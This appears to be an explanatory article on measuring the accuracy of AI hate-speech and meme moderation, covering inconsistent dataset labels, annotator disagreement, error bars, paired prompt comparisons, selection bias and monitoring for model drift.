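Datasets differ in how they treat incivility and intolerance. *AHA-Memes* labels an insult "not hateful" if it doesn't target a protected group. Bluesky has separate labels for rudeness and intolerance, and both count as unsafe. Suppose a test has 100 memes, of which 20 are intolerant, 30 are merely uncivil and 50 are neither. The table gives the accuracy of two models under each way of labelling.

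| Model | Only intolerance counts as harmful | Both count as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the 20 intolerant memes | 100% | 70% |
| Flags the intolerant and the uncivil memes | 70% | 100% |

Both models read every meme correctly, but each loses 30 points on one dataset because it uses the other dataset's definition. Agreement with one set of labels is therefore not the same as being correct.

*From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) relabelled five meme datasets under one shared definition and changed between 2.26% and 36.54% of the labels in each dataset, mainly because the datasets had defined their tasks differently. A model that matched the new labels perfectly would score about 63% on the old labels of the most affected dataset.

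A platform should therefore label its test posts under its own policy, record rudeness and intolerance separately, and keep every annotator's label rather than only the majority's. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used such labels for 300 posts that TikTok had removed around a German state election. Annotators agreed well on whether a post was political (alpha 0.81) but much less on whether it was intolerant (0.48). The researchers scored models against the majority label only on questions with an alpha of at least 0.667.

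For the other questions, they compared the share of "yes" answers in five runs of the model with the share of annotators who answered "yes". One of their measures, the Brier score, squares the difference. If three of five annotators call a post intolerant and the model does so in all five runs, the score is (1.0 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A model that says "yes" in three runs scores 0, the best possible result.

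On intolerance, medium-sized models did better than the largest ones (lower scores are better). Gemma 3 scored 0.17 with 12 billion parameters and 0.31 with 27 billion, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.12 with 7 billion and 0.20 with 72 billion. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them too confident. A simpler possibility is that the medium-sized models answered "no" more often, which would lower their scores if most annotators also answered "no".

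### How much of a difference is noise?

Even with perfect labels, a test covers only a sample of the posts that a platform receives. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy score:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items)

For an accuracy of 58% on 500 memes, this is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 500) ≈ 0.022

If a prompt scores 58% on 500 memes, the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4.3 points either way, so the result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 54% to 62%. Halving the margin takes four times as many memes. If two prompts both score about 58% on separate samples of 500, the margin on the difference is about 6.1 points, which is larger than many published differences between prompts.

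The problem is worse for rare classes. The random Bluesky sample contains only about 27 unsafe posts, so Gemini 3.5's recall has a margin of error of roughly 18 points.

Repeating each item helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is evenly spread, averaging four answers per item halves the variance, which would reduce a margin of 4.3 points to about 3.1. Even unlimited repeats would leave about 2.5 points, because the score still depends on which items were chosen. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from item to item.

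Testing both prompts on the same memes is usually more effective. If b is the number of memes that only prompt B gets right, a the number that only prompt A gets right, and n the total, then B's lead is (b − a) / n and

standard error of the lead = √(a + b − (b − a)² / n) / n

Suppose B leads by three points on 500 memes.

| | Few verdicts differ | Many verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 15 | 45 |
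| Only B is right | 30 | 60 |
| B's lead | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 95% margin | 2.6 points | 4.0 points |

The lead is larger than the margin in the first case but not in the second. Two overall scores can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to publish the verdict on each item or at least the two counts.

### Choosing and testing a prompt

Choosing the highest-scoring of several prompts also tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose eight prompts all have a true accuracy of 58% and a developer tests each on 500 memes. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 61% on average. If the developer uses the same memes for all eight and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, it will be about 60%. The chosen prompt therefore looks two or three points better than it is. This bias could explain many small gains, but not LLaVA's gain of more than nine points in the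 eight-prompt experiment of 2024.

Significance tests have the same problem. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and even if all eight are equally good, there is about a 50% chance that at least one pair will appear to differ significantly. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison, including those a researcher might leave out of a report. Under its stricter method, the strongest of 28 differences counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than about 0.2% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

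The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to split the labelled posts. With 1,000 posts, a developer can write and compare prompts on 500, pick one, and run it once on the other 500. The second score is free of this bias as long as the developer doesn't adjust the prompt after seeing it. The developer should report that score with its margin of error, followed by the lowest, median and highest scores of several equivalent wordings on the same 500 posts.

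These extra runs don't enlarge the sample. Five wordings on 500 memes give 2,500 verdicts, and treating them as independent would shrink the calculated margin of error from 4.3 points to 1.9. But if the model tends to misclassify the same memes under every wording, the true margin stays close to 4.3. Near-copies of a meme cause the same problem, as do tests that pair one image with several policies.

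*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for related answers by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. For memes, software would repeatedly draw 500 memes at random from the set of 500, allowing repeats and keeping each meme's verdicts together, then measure how much the score varies across draws. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error three times as large.

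An overall score can also hide a systematic error. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it or a similar word at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Because replies often address someone, Haiku's labels made conversations appear to grow more toxic as they went on, while the human labels showed a slight decline. The study covers only text, but the same error could affect memes, since their captions can also address the viewer.

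A developer should report misses and false alarms separately for each targeted group and each language. This requires more labelled posts than an overall score does. If 500 memes cover ten groups equally, each group has 50, and the margin of error at 58% accuracy is almost 14 percentage points. Some items may also contain text written to influence the model, so the test set should include these as a separate category.

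After launch, a developer can detect changes in the model by running the chosen prompt on a fixed set of posts at regular intervals. The developer first needs to measure how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed, which can be done by running the prompt twice on the same day. If those two runs disagree on 12 of 500 posts and an updated model disagrees with the old one on 30, the update has probably changed how the model applies the policy. Disagreement on 13 would not suggest a change. People should review the posts whose verdicts changed, since the new verdicts may be better.
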